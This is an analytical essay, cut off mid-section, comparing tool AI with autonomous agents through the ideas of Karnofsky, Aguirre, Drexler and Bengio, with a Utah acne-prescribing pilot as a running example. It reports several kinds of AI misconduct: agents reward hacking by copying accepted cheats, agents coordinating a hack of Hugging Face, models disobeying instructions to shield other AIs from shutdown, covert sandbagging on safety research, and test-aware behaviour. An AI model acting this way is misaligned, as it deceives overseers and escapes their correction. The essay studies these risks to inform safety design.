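# Augmenting institutions with AI or building autonomous general systems: the case for tools and the race objection

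## Tools, agents and the argument in outline

An AI system can work as a tool or as an agent. A tool produces an answer or a plan for a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent takes actions itself, usually many in a row, to reach a goal. Since the early 2010s, some researchers have argued that developers should build powerful AI as tools that make people and institutions better at their work, and should hold back from building general systems that act on their own. The main objection is that competition will not let developers hold back, because those who do will lose ground to those who don't.

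Utah offers a small, current example of the choice. On 5 October 2026 a New York company, Nolla Health, began offering acne prescriptions there that are written by software instead of a doctor. Patients scan their faces with the company's app and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne, then uses the score and the history to choose from eight topical medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. The state's conditions, listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*,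 are slightly stricter. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the opening stage, and a company can apply to leave that stage only after its software and the physicians have agreed in at least 95 per cent of cases.

The software can stay the same between patient 100 and patient 101, and it would pick the same cream for the same face. It is a tool for patient 100 because a doctor checks its choice before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Nobody does this for patient 101, so the software is then an agent, though a very limited one with a single kind of action. The stakes are low, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Even so, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said that AI tools can help but should not practise medicine on their own. The consumer group Public Citizen had already complained in its *Letter to Utah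 Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent in May, that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in several pilots of this kind.

Utah can reverse the move because it controls the pilot. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under human review. But no single regulator has authority over all the companies and countries that build AI, which makes the larger argument difficult.

### Karnofsky's two steps

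The distinction between tools and agents, in its usual form, comes from a charity evaluation. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the safety of future AI. The institute expected somebody to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and had in mind one far above the human level. It expected the AGI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and wanted to find a formula that would be good for people. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute built such a system and believed it had the formula right, because everything would depend on an untested theory. He asked, in effect, why anyone should build a system that acts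 at all.

In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given the existing data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well on *P*. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its leading candidates with a score for each.

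Neither step of the tool version is an instruction to make *P* large in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, though it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He distinguished it from an "oracle", a question-answering AI with goals of its own that people try to keep in a box. The scheme also suggests that wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the executing. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allows this separation and suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general does too.

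Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected to the proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), renaming it a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". According to the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosted the exchange, he held that tool AI runs into similar difficulties of specification and safety. Planning does pose a real problem. If a plan is too long or too clever for its reader to judge, showing it on a screen protects nobody, because the reader carries it out on trust. Karnofsky's proposal partly addresses this by requiring the tool's summary to include intermediate outcomes and alternatives. But the tool would still have to explain its plans well, and leaving out the "execute" line does not ensure that it will.

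Karnofsky did not mean the line between tools and agents to be permanent. A tool that needed more data would ordinarily recommend how to collect it, though he allowed it a small, fixed set of safe actions, such as queries through Google's programming interface. People could then drop particular review steps in particular domains once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended. Utah is doing roughly this with acne cream. On this view, the case for tools is a case for extending autonomy slowly and on evidence, not for permanently banning machines that act. It leaves open what would stop people from extending autonomy faster than the evidence allows.

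### Aguirre's three properties

Unlike Karnofsky's yes-or-no scheme, the test in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is graded. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, rates a system on autonomy (how far it acts without a person approving each step), generality (how broad a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how competent it is at cognitive tasks). Aguirre sees the danger in combining all three at a high level. Only people had that combination when he wrote, and he thinks it would enable a system to replace people wholesale. He reserves the term "full" AGI for an AI at or above top expert level in essentially all human cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for anything well beyond that.

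Aguirre's argument that combining generality, autonomy and high capability matters more than any one of them starts from unpredictability. Nobody can predict each move of a strong chess program, but everybody knows it will play chess. With a general system, even the kinds of things it will do are hard to foresee. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it turned out to have many abilities they had not planned. A passive system's unexpected behavior appears only as words on a screen, whereas an autonomous system can take an unexpected action that no person has reviewed. Once the system outperforms the people in charge of it, they are less likely to notice and correct that action.

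Systems with only one of the properties worry Aguirre much less. His examples in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person and does nothing else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take serious work to manage. Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can take a leg off but, unlike a pet tiger, has no inclinations.

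Aguirre's "Tool AI" is also a wider class than Karnofsky's. The table of AI types in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents" under that heading, so a program that acts for itself may qualify if it stays within tight bounds. Aguirre sets two conditions on control. People must stay centrally involved and not delegate the key decisions, and to the extent that a system does act alone, its makers must supply a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always switch the system off. He wrote that in 2025 this was feasible only for quite short programs and simple properties, so the wider class depended on a technique that still needed much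 more development.

Karnofsky's narrower sense of "tool" is more useful for the question of competition because it isolates the person's decision, the step a rival could gain by leaving out.

### Hard cases

A self-driving car is plainly an agent by Karnofsky's test. It works out a route and steers without a passenger approving each turn, whereas Google Maps only displays a route. But the car falls outside Aguirre's danger zone because all it does is drive, and engineers can count its crashes per mile as they would for any other machine. The results differ because Karnofsky's test depends on who acts, while Aguirre's is an estimate of how much harm a system could do, and a self-driving car poses little threat to anyone beyond the road.

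AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicts the shapes of proteins. It outputs a structure but does not choose among actions; a biologist decides what to do with the result. The example matters to the argument because it shows that a highly capable system need not be autonomous or general.

A chat model that only answers questions is a tool, but one with a browser is harder to classify. Developers can add what Aguirre calls tooling (the means to search the web, edit documents or run programs) and scaffolding (software that feeds the model's output back to it so that it can continue). Language models, he notes, "can be made agents via wrappers". If the browser only fetches pages, the result is still close to Karnofsky's tool with its small set of safe queries. Once the model can submit forms, spend money or send messages without asking, it is an agent, though its parameters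 may not have changed. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the two steps can be separated, but the separation is hard to rely on. A customer with access to the model can add the execution step that the developer left out, so selling only a tool does not determine how people will use it.

A person who approves every output unread is formally a human in the loop, meaning someone whose approval the system must have before its output takes effect. A diagram of the system would look just like Karnofsky's tool, but in practice the machine decides. Aguirre's condition that people must not delegate the key decisions rules this arrangement out. The definition of a tool must rule it out too, by requiring that the person be in a position to say no and sometimes have a reason to. Utah's threshold suggests that careful review is hard to sustain, because a physician who has agreed with the software in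 95 of 100 cases has good grounds for reading the next one less closely. The record that justifies loosening review therefore also tempts reviewers to loosen it early, on their own.

Some writers object to calling any software an agent. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's televised claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and reflect on itself, which machines currently cannot do. This is a legitimate philosophical use of the word, but the engineering sense requires much less. The acne software is an agent in the engineering sense because it sends the prescription, even though it has no real intentions.

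### The argument and the objection to it

The idea of using computers to strengthen people rather than replace them is much older than the debate over AGI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while machines do the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think: finding figures, converting them and plotting them. He contrasted this partnership with automation, in which machines take over the work and the remaining operators are there "more to help than to be helped". Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) named the idea augmentation, by which he meant raising a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems.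 He imagined an architect whose computer "clerk" works out that a window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and leaves the architect to decide what to do about it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with their equipment, language and methods. His approach extends readily to a hospital or a ministry, which has equipment, language and methods of its own. Licklider, though, conceded that machines would probably come to out-think people in most things, and he proposed symbiosis only for the interim, which might last 10 years or 500.

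The modern argument asks developers to prolong that interim on purpose. It has three premises:

1. Highly capable, autonomous, general systems carry risks that tools do not.
2. Tools can deliver most of the benefits that people want from AI.
3. Developers can choose the tool path and keep to it.

The premise about risk allows that tools can do harm, and Aguirre lists several ways they could. A capable tool could do the work of a team of chemists for someone with bad intentions. Others could flood public debate with imitation people, lower the value of some kinds of work, or manipulate their users for profit. He claims that societies can govern such risks with familiar kinds of laws and institutions, but that nobody could govern a system that outperforms people at everything and acts on its own. Even for tools, he says only that governing them is "probably" manageable. The premise is weakest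 in the case Yudkowsky raised, a very capable tool whose plans people follow because they cannot check them.

Aguirre says that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Many of the most capable systems are already narrow, and medicine has plenty of biologists and chemists who would do more with better instruments. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive, but argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits if people waited until they could build AGI safely, whereas rushing could lose them everything. The exceptions are the people who would die in the meantime, and their number depends on how much slower the tools turn out to be.

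The race objection is that developers will not keep to tools because restraint cannot last when competitors who forgo it gain at the expense of those who keep it. Restraint here means building or releasing a system that is less capable or less autonomous than the developer could manage, or doing so later than it could. The rewards for building general systems are large. Aguirre writes that a company with such a system can try all markets at once instead of choosing one, and that companies hope to capture a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output by automating labour. Governments fear that a rival will get a decisive military advantage.

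The earlier record of tool-like AI offers little reassurance here. Aguirre observes that general models worked mostly as assistants up to early 2025, partly by design but largely because they were too unreliable to be trusted with complicated actions. Because errors compound, a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time at 97 per cent reliability per step (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), but about 98 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent. On this account, developers had mostly been unable to build more autonomous systems rather than choosing not to, and they were gaining that ability.

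If agents outperform tools, the objection also applies to the premise about benefits. Licklider's figure allows a rough illustration. Suppose a tool instantly did all of the 85 per cent of the work that was clerical and left the other 15 per cent to the person. The whole job would then go 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, and no improvement in the machine could raise that further. An agent that also made the decisions would not have this limit. (The figure comes from Licklider's observation of himself in 1957, so only the form of the calculation deserves any weight, and speed is worth nothing if the agent decides badly.) Any remaining gap between the agent and the tool with its user weakens the argument in two ways, because it is a benefit that the tool path gives up and a reward for whoever abandons that path. If the gap is small, restraint gives up little and may well hold. The essayist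 Gwern Branwen, replying to Karnofsky, argues that the gap will be large.

Karnofsky knew of the race objection before he published, but his answer to it is narrow. He wrote that a programmer who would unleash an agent to gain power is already ignoring ordinary caution, and would not use the Singularity Institute's safety theory either. In that case, the world would need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the institute. But Karnofsky thereby concedes that somebody has to police the tool path, and he does not say who could.

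Aguirre argues that an AGI would absorb power rather than confer it, so the winner of the race would gain nothing and the racers are mistaken about their own interests. He has continued to make the case for tools, most recently in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May. Even if he is right about where the race ends, companies still have a reason to take each step towards it. A company that makes its product slightly more autonomous this year earns revenue this year, whatever happens to the eventual winner. Aguirre himself looks to governments, rather than the companies' good sense, to enforce limits.

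The leading public models of late 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers who wanted to offer only tools would now have to withdraw or restrict products that their customers use.

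## Organising AI systems the way institutions organise people

People who already use agents are unlikely to go back to software that only gives advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed letting AI systems act, but giving each one a limited job inside a larger organisation, as a hospital does with its staff. If such an organisation can do everything a single general agent could, nobody gains an advantage by building the general agent, and the race objection is much weaker.

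### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system with a bounded task, meaning one that limits the result to be produced, the resources used and the time taken. Translation is Drexler's favourite example. A superb translation program would need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use that knowledge only to translate texts.

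A collection of such services would have gaps, which Drexler proposes filling with services that build other services. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the ones that make up AI development, such as designing training methods, running tests and finding out what a customer wants. Someone with a job that no existing service covers could then order a new service. The collection as a whole could do anything an AGI could, although no single system in it would need to be general. Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in the name as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

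By the same argument, AI could improve very quickly without any program rewriting itself. Research services produce better algorithms, developers use these to build better research services, and the cycle repeats. Earlier writers had mostly pictured this loop inside one machine that modifies its own code. In Drexler's version, the finished products can stay fixed, so developers can test them thoroughly before release. A translation program, for example, contains none of the systems used to develop it.

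In this scheme, agents are one kind of product. A self-driving car provides a service, and by Karnofsky's test it is also an agent. Drexler cares more about whether a system has a bounded task or open-ended goals. His view is close to that of Aguirre, whose wider class of tools also includes narrow agents. But Drexler does not ask anyone to slow down. He thinks basic AI research could run very fast with little human guidance, because better algorithms are only building blocks. He wants humans to guide the development of applications, where finding out what people want is part of making a useful product.

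Drexler concedes that AI services could empower criminals or help somebody build a dangerous AGI, and that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks somebody will probably build an AGI unless others actively prevent it, simply because so many people want to. But he claims that the practical reasons for building one, commercial and military, are surprisingly weak.

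### A vaccine programme in four stages

Drexler later developed the idea into a pattern he calls "agency architectures", set out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), a synthesis of two years of essays. He takes the pattern from how people already run large projects that no participant fully understands, such as a Moon landing. Planning teams draft alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out limited tasks on limited budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change.

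Suppose that a health ministry wants to protect its population against a new respiratory virus. (The case and its figures are invented, though Drexler's 2019 report treats biomedical research along similar lines.) Several models, preferably from different developers, each draft a programme covering what kind of vaccine to develop, how to test it and who should get it first. Other models have the job of finding faults, such as a plan's reliance on deep-freezers that rural clinics do not have. Three plans survive:

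| Plan | Expected coverage | Cost | Time to first doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 per cent | £400 million | 9 months |
| B | 70 per cent | £250 million | 12 months |
| C | 65 per cent | £300 million | 14 months |

The software can discard plan C because plan B is better on every measure. Drexler recommends this test, the Pareto criterion, for sorting options. The software cannot choose between A and B, because that would require a rate of exchange between money, months and immunised people, and nobody has supplied one.

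So the ministers decide, with other models advising them on each plan's risks and trade-offs. They choose plan B on the condition that care homes come first. Drexler warns that if developers reward an advisory model whenever ministers follow its advice, it will learn to be persuasive. Scoring the model only on how well a plan would work if adopted removes that incentive.

Specialised systems then carry out the pieces. One has three weeks and a fixed amount of computing time to design candidate vaccine proteins. Another schedules the laboratory work. Once there are doses, a third sends them to clinics. This third system is clearly an agent, because it can reroute a lorry around a flooded road without asking anybody, but it cannot order more vaccine or move care homes down the priority list. Doctors still run the trials, and a regulator still licenses the vaccine. Drexler counts this oversight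 as part of the task, and the law generally requires it.

Meanwhile, monitoring systems look for side effects and districts where coverage lags. They report to the ministry, not to the systems they check. If serious reactions exceed a threshold the ministers set beforehand, deliveries stop at once. Otherwise, the ministry uses the reports in its next round of decisions. It might send out mobile clinics, or change its aim and concentrate on people over 70.

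Drexler responds to the complaint that people are too slow by agreeing that speed will push militaries and trading firms to hand tactical decisions to machines. He argues that strategy is different because people can decide in advance how a system should respond to an emergency. For example, American nuclear planners have revised their strategy over decades, and it still allows for an almost immediate strike. This argument doesn't address how much is lost by waiting for human approval in more ordinary work.

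### Bounded tasks and the drive for power

Drexler contrasts a divided programme like this one with a scenario from the researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent has the task of curing cancer. The agent might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, because nothing in its goal rules that out. The scenario draws on instrumental convergence, the idea, set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, that agents with very different goals would find the same subgoals useful, including staying in operation and acquiring resources. Even a narrow goal can have this effect. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

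Drexler replies that the argument holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A program given three weeks to design a protein does not advance that goal by running for a fourth. If its developers also reward it for working quickly and using few resources, that training discourages it from hoarding computers. Minsky's chess machine has a narrow subject but no limit on time or resources, so it doesn't count as a service in Drexler's sense.

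This reasoning is sound for the protein designer but much less reassuring about the models that write the plans. In the discussion under Shah's summary, the writer Wei Dai imagined a bounded service asked for a plan to cure cancer. It could finish on time and within budget and still produce a plan that involved deceiving anybody who might interfere. The planner would have no goals of its own, and the danger would begin when somebody carried out the plan. Shah answered that people can inspect a written plan more easily than a motive inside a machine, but that helps only if they read the plan. Dai was picturing a developer in a hurry who optimises the plans for another machine to execute directly. The organisation as a whole would then have the "execute" step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out of the individual program.

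Long jobs raise a further problem. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo asks who would combine all the services. An overseer that allocates work among them would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for years, which would give it ordinary reasons to stay switched on and protect its budget. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer itself into smaller services. If so, they disagree about whether those services could do the job as well as a single overseer.

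The claim that AI systems will not develop a drive for power if their tasks are bounded is convincing, but it does not show that every job worth doing can be usefully bounded. Drexler himself says developers need to study how combined services might start to behave like an agent. He also accepts that a whole economy of services would tend to accumulate resources and technology, as economies do now, though he sees no single will directing this.

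### Collusion and imitation

Checks and balances among AI systems are of little use if the systems collude, but Drexler thinks designers can prevent this fairly easily. Collusion is easier in a small group of similar participants who deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder in a large, varied group whose members know little about one another's situations and where any one of them can expose the scheme. Designers have good reasons to want a large, varied group anyway, because several competing planners give better plans than one and a variety of critics finds more mistakes. Drexler also suggests giving each problem to fixed copies of a system that remember nothing of earlier problems and receive only the information they need.

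Agents can spread bad behaviour without conspiring, though. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were forbidden to write code to fit particular tests, and were told to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

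When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let each one open a file of its teammates' code. An automatic check labelled any code in the file that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, a reviewing model read the code and kept nearly all the cheats out of the output, approving only 1 of 172. But the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated.

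Vaid's agents cheated without colluding. Colluders share an improper aim and rely on one another to cooperate, so one defector can ruin the scheme. Each of Vaid's agents worked on a private copy of the task and could cheat without another's help. When the cheating agent recommended its method in a team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. One is that agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat. After reading a single sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. The other is that the file shows agents how to cheat, since it contains code that passes the faulty test, which no honest solution does. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments support both.

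Drexler's claim about collusion therefore survives, but some of his precautions do not work against imitation. Adding members makes a conspiracy harder to hold together, but it may give imitators more examples to copy. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A dissenter can wreck a conspiracy at any point, but an honest agent's warning worked far better before the cheat had been approved. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent if the record already marked it as accepted.

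These results give more support to other parts of Drexler's advice. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Using a variety of models probably helps too. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Vaid also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. That may not generalise, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

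Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before it is accepted. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages should not be applied to a health ministry. Real coordination can also happen. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

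### Structure in place of trust

Drexler's most ambitious claim is that a good structure can produce trustworthy results from untrusted components. Developers could then use powerful systems, even for safety work, without first proving that each one is safe. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds the condition that no single component should be critical.

Using several AI critics makes a dangerous flaw in a plan less likely to be missed, to the extent that the critics make their mistakes independently. Suppose each critic notices the flaw 60 per cent of the time. If five critics make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But if the five are copies of one model with one blind spot, they miss it together, and the chance stays at 40 per cent. Real critics will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the number of critics in a design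 does not show how independent they are.

The condition about critical components is also hard to meet. In Vaid's teams, the automatic check was critical. It passed bad code and labelled it as fine, and the fault spread through the team because agents could build on one another's work. The imaginary ministry's coverage figures are a similar weak point. If they leave out people who never registered with a doctor, the planners, the dispatch system and the monitors will all rely on the same wrong figures.

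Human institutions rely on trustworthy people as well as structure. A bank requires two signatures on a large transfer, but it also checks its cashiers' references. A structure like Drexler's reduces how much we need to trust each part, which is valuable when nobody can verify the parts. It concentrates the remaining trust in the tests, the shared records, and the person who chooses between plans, because the other parts rely on them.

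### One integrated agent or many services

The race objection is less about whether a set of services is safe than about whether it can keep up. Ngo argues that it is hard to make powerful services individually safe, and also hard to combine weak ones into something that competes with a unified agent.

He expects the unified agent to win, partly because many complex tasks are hard to divide. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that between one service that understands and another that writes. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in a system that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

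Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of machine learning. Researchers in computer vision and language once built systems out of hand-designed stages, but systems trained end to end, directly from raw input to final output, overtook them. Shah therefore expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them once developers had enough computing power and data.

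Drexler replied, in emails with Shah that Shah quotes, that putting everything into a closed box creates only an "illusion of simplicity". An integrated agent that can design an aircraft must still work out what the client wants, turn that into specifications, generate designs and test them. People divide engineering work along much the same lines. Drexler also has no objection to end-to-end training within a task. A set of services could include one that coordinates the others, so that the user deals with a single seamless system.

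That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AGI would get its abilities without any work, but it does not address Shah's point that training finds better internal divisions than engineers do. Large language models have since given Shah and Ngo some support, because one trained network can translate, summarise and write code. But developers divide the work again when they use these models. Drexler notes that many of the best results now come from compound systems with several components, and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. General training and specialised use are therefore compatible. However, the convenient way to get specialised systems is to give many copies of one model different instructions, which loses the independence that Drexler's checks depend on.

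Shah later separated two questions that the debate had conflated. He and Drexler disagreed about whether future systems will be modular or integrated. He was less sure that they disagreed about whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals of its own. He thought it reasonable to expect even opaque, integrated systems to be specialised for bounded tasks. A company in a race could lose the transparency of separate services without necessarily building an agent that tries to control the world.

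People might still lose their place in such an arrangement. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. The company has no reason to keep the executive, so it merges the systems and tells the result to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats, but he doubts that it would happen much. He argues that a system that makes excellent decisions can just as well offer excellent options, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. But executives may not get to decide, because shareholders can replace one who slows the company down. Drexler himself makes an exception for leaders who lose the trust of somebody more powerful. In later work, he proposes that abundance, uncertainty and verification could ease such competition between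 rivals.

### Institutions with AI inside them

Drexler takes institutions as a model of good engineering, while Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see them as messier. They class large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote the text it learned from, even though the user seems to be dealing with a machine. Like Drexler, they think it is a mistake to see such models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

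On their account, these technologies all compress a complicated world into summaries that people can work with, such as prices and census categories. Every summary discards something, and the choice of what to discard creates winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good wheat into poor wheat to reach a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The table of three plans in the vaccine example is also a summary. Whoever decided that it should list coverage, cost and time, but not which districts wait longest, had already made part of the ministers' decision.

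Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that anyone can separate choosing a policy from carrying it out as cleanly as a four-stage scheme suggests. Following the political scientist Herbert Simon, they argue that officials at every level have to balance aims that can't be measured on a common scale, and often redefine those aims as they work. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, which no formula could do. Much coordination comes from people adjusting to one another without orders. A nurse who moves a clinic's hours because they clash with market day is setting policy in a small way. A dispatch system confined to its assigned task would not change the hours. If it were free to change them, it would be making choices that the scheme reserves for ministers.

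Leaders in Beijing have monitored provincial officials through statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation to continue if senior officials turn to reports written by language models, because junior officials can influence the documents that the models read. This problem is more ordinary than collusion among machines and may well be more common. Their evidence comes from human bureaucracies and early experience with AI, so it suggests where Drexler's scheme might fail but does not show how often it would.

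James Evans worked with Farrell and Shalizi on the idea of AI as a social technology, but he is much more welcoming to agents than they are. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of agents to work with people in shifting combinations. Developers usually make models behave by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Evans and his colleagues think this resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. They argue that a courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want similar roles and rules for agents.

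They also apply this to government. An AI system at the labour department might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and one in the judicial branch might check whether the executive's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would stay in the loop, working alongside agents in various roles but not necessarily approving each action. This arrangement is looser than Drexler's, in which people choose among the strategic plans, and much looser than Karnofsky's.

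The courtroom comparison leaves out some of what makes courts work. Judges train for years, step aside from relatives' cases, and can have their rulings overturned by other judges. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves and divide a task among the copies, so an auditor and the system it audits could easily be the same model in two roles. They offer no test of whether agents would keep to their defined roles in that situation. Vaid's results give some reason to doubt it, because agents explicitly told not to cheat mostly cheated once the record showed that a teammate had got away with it.

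Their case for public auditors also bears on competition. They argue that without its own AI, the US Securities and Exchange Commission would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to police trading platforms that run on AI. A regulator needs systems roughly as capable as those of the companies it oversees, and has to upgrade them whenever the companies improve theirs.

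## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

An organisation like Drexler's relies heavily on AI systems that check other systems' work, and developers usually train the checkers in the same way as the systems they check. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to train a checker differently. His proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a program that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Karnofsky's scheme did not ensure that a tool would describe its plans honestly, and Bengio is trying to solve that problem.

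### Goals that nobody specified

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the usual way of training AI produces goals that no developer chose. Developers first train a model to imitate a vast amount of human writing. People write with purposes, and most of them want to stay alive and get their way, so a model that imitates them well may pick up those drives. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. If the rewarded result is an answer that a human rater likes, the model has an incentive to flatter the rater.

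Choosing the rewards more carefully only partly helps. A goal can have loopholes, as a tax law does, and a capable system is good at finding them. A model can also learn a goal that produces the intended behavior throughout training but different behavior afterwards. Bengio and his co-authors worry most about self-preservation, one of the subgoals in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence. In the extreme case, a system could take over the mechanism that issues its rewards, and would then have a strong reason to stop people from taking it back.

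In an April 2026 interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation. Wiblin expected most of the trouble to come from training models to pursue explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both, and cited experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is hard to see how this would earn a model reward, but models could have learned it by imitating people, who protect their own kind.

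In a newer case, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Findings like these show that training instils tendencies developers didn't intend, but not that those tendencies amount to a lasting goal that a model would pursue against resistance, which the worst scenarios require. Bengio accepts that companies may fix the faults. He objects to relying on it, partly because the most advanced models can detect tests and behave differently during them, and partly because he considers even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe too high.

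His alternative starts from the idea that agency combines affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats each as a matter of degree. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, but even a very accurate physics simulation has no preference about where an apple lands. Taking away any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. LawZero wants to limit affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible. Generality, one of Aguirre's three properties, is not on this list, so a Scientist AI could know about everything from chemistry to politics.

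Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to inspect because a preference may be hidden among a model's billions of parameters, while the actions a program can take are easy to list. LawZero therefore focuses on training the model in a way that makes a preference unlikely to form.

### Separating facts from claims

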